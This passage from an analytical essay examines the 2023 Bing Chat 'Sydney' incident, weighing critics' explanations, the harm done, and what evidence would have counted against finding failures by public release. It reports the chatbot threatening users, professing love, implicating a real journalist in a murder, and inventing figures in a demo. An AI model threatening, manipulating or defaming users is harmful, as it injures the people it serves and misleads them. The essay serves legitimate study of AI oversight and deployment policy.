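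The cap contained the failure without correcting it, so Smith's word "fix" is too strong. Even a better fix would not have answered the critics' further complaint that nobody outside Microsoft or OpenAI could say why Sydney had happened, and that the companies might not have known themselves.

Karnofsky had no access to Bing Chat when he wrote *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* and relied on tweets and articles. He guessed that it was acting out a story like those it had seen before, and that it had received less of the training that makes chatbots polite. He wrote that this "could be straightforward to fix", and he did not think Bing Chat itself posed any risk of a global catastrophe. He was more disturbed that everyone had to guess, and wrote that companies were racing to build larger "digital brains" without knowing what they had made.

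Hubinger was more alarmed and more specific. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, he called the examples "definitely worse" than anything he had seen people trick ChatGPT into writing. He also worried that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. That idea has not held up well as an explanation of this case, but he deserves some credit for proposing something that evidence could disprove.

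Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, thought better training would not help much. In TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*, he compared such training to putting "a nice little mask" with a smiley face on something alien, a mask that stays on until an unexpected prompt knocks it off. "We cannot bound what these systems do at all," he said. He called Sydney "a warning shot" and "the type of system that I expect will become existentially dangerous".

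Leahy's picture fits the Copilot replies of 2024 fairly well, since a request to leave out emojis was enough to produce threats. But it is very hard to test, because it can explain misbehavior as the mask slipping and years of good behavior as a mask that fits better. The experiments on persona drift somewhat support the idea that an assistant is one of many characters a model can write. However, the other characters in those experiments included consultants and bards, so the results don't show that something hostile lies underneath.

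After the release, the public had hundreds of pages of Sydney's replies but no account of what had produced them. A reader of Zvi's February roundup later complained there that neither company had ever explained what went wrong. They thought Bing Chat would make an excellent "model organism", a system that researchers keep and study because it has the fault they want to understand. Microsoft has kept the model to itself, so any learning of the kind that justifies iterative deployment happened mostly inside the company.

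### How much harm it did

Bing Chat seems to have done little lasting harm. Its insults stunned O'Brien, and Roose lost a night's sleep, but no published account from February 2023 describes anyone suffering worse. Mehdi told NPR that Microsoft did not regret the release and had "absolutely" expected to find a handful of scenarios that went wrong.

The harm stayed small mainly because the chatbot could only write text. Von Hagen told TIME that he did not feel at risk of revenge, since the tool's abilities were limited, but that he was "scared in the long term". If the same model had been able to send email, it might have followed its threat to report him with a message to the police. The limited harm from finding Sydney by release is therefore weak evidence about how much harm would come from finding a similar failure that way in a system that can act.

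OpenAI partly conceded this in its February plan. It wrote that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment "could shift", and that it would then significantly change its approach. It named dangers such as helping malicious actors and speeding up an unsafe race, but did not say how anyone would recognize that the balance had shifted.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted AI systems to meet safety criteria before release. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that products in other industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches, must meet such criteria before they can be sold, and that "It is for the provider to show that their systems meet these criteria."

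Russell used Sydney as an example of a system with unknown objectives. People write with goals, such as winning an argument or persuading someone to marry them, and a model that imitates their writing may learn to pursue the same goals. Russell thought something in Roose's conversation had activated a "marry me" goal, and he called Microsoft's limit of five prompts per conversation a "panicked response." Karnofsky's guess that the model was following a familiar story would explain the same transcript without the model having a goal of its own, and we can't tell from the transcript which explanation is right.

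Russell proposed that regulators take a system off the market immediately if it showed unacceptable behavior, such as defaming real people. Bing Chat claimed to have evidence tying O'Brien to a murder. Under Russell's rule, Microsoft would presumably have had to withdraw the chatbot on 15 February instead of shortening its conversations two days later.

Requiring developers to prove safety before release is also difficult, because someone has to write the criteria. Probably nobody in 2022 would have written one that prohibited a search engine from telling users it loved them. Russell admitted that nobody yet knew how to write a criterion that would rule out only the most dangerous systems. He considered his basic requirements necessary but not sufficient, and hoped they would push developers to do more research on predictable systems.

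*What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* (2023), a post by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, treats the case mostly as evidence about companies. In its view, Bing revealed a little about how careful large corporations would be.

### Why this failure was easy to see

Users found Sydney quickly in February partly because the failure was unusually easy to spot. The hostility was written out in the replies, so noticing it took no special knowledge. The behavior was also strange, and Willison wrote that it kept getting "weirder and more darkly entertaining". A single screenshot could show most of an outburst. The failure also embarrassed Microsoft while it was competing with Google, which gave the company a commercial reason to act immediately.

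Other failures of the same product had few of these qualities. In Microsoft's demonstration to journalists, Bing Chat made up some of the figures in its summary of a financial report. Invented figures look just like real ones, and Microsoft's staff evidently missed them. Willison asked whether nobody had thought to check the examples in advance. It is even harder to catch a chatbot agreeing too readily with its users, because they may enjoy the conversation and have no reason to complain.

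Even a failure that was easy to spot needed people to pay attention to it. The Indian replies were just as strange and visible, but they were on a public website for 89 days before Schmidt found them. By then thousands of people knew what to look for. Release lets users see a failure, but their reports still have to reach someone who can act on them.

### What would have counted against the claim

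A policy of finding failures by release can easily look successful, because each failure that users find is evidence that release works, while the ones they haven't found aren't counted. A fair test requires someone to state beforehand which observations would count against the policy.

| Observation | What it counts against | Did it happen? | Did anyone name it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users report the failure, and months pass without a visible response | Release leads to correction | Yes, in India | No |
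| Hostility returns as the cap rises | Microsoft fixed it quickly | No public wave of cases | No |
| Someone comes to serious harm before the developer acts | Release is a cheap way to learn | No known case in 2023 | No |
| A finished model of the same family behaves well | Such failures are hard to remove from larger models | Yes, with GPT-4 in March 2023 | Roughly, by Hubinger |

None of the public statements from Microsoft or OpenAI in February 2023 specified a result that would have changed either company's mind. Mehdi expected a handful of bad scenarios but did not say how many would be too many. Microsoft said most users would not run into the problem, without giving a rate that anyone could check.

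The critics did only slightly better. Leahy named nothing that would have reassured him. Karnofsky predicted that Bing Chat would "act less weird over time", and it did, but he had already added that the improvement "might even provide false reassurance". He may well be right, but this means good behavior could not count against his worry.

The row about India is the only one that clearly counts against the advocates of release, and nobody had agreed beforehand to treat it as evidence. Before the launch, Microsoft could have committed to answering any report of a threatening reply within a week, or to withdrawing the chat if such reports passed a certain number. Alexander asked OpenAI for similar commitments on its larger promises, with firm triggers "to prevent goalpost-moving later". He included a reminder to check on 1 March 2024 whether anything had come of it.
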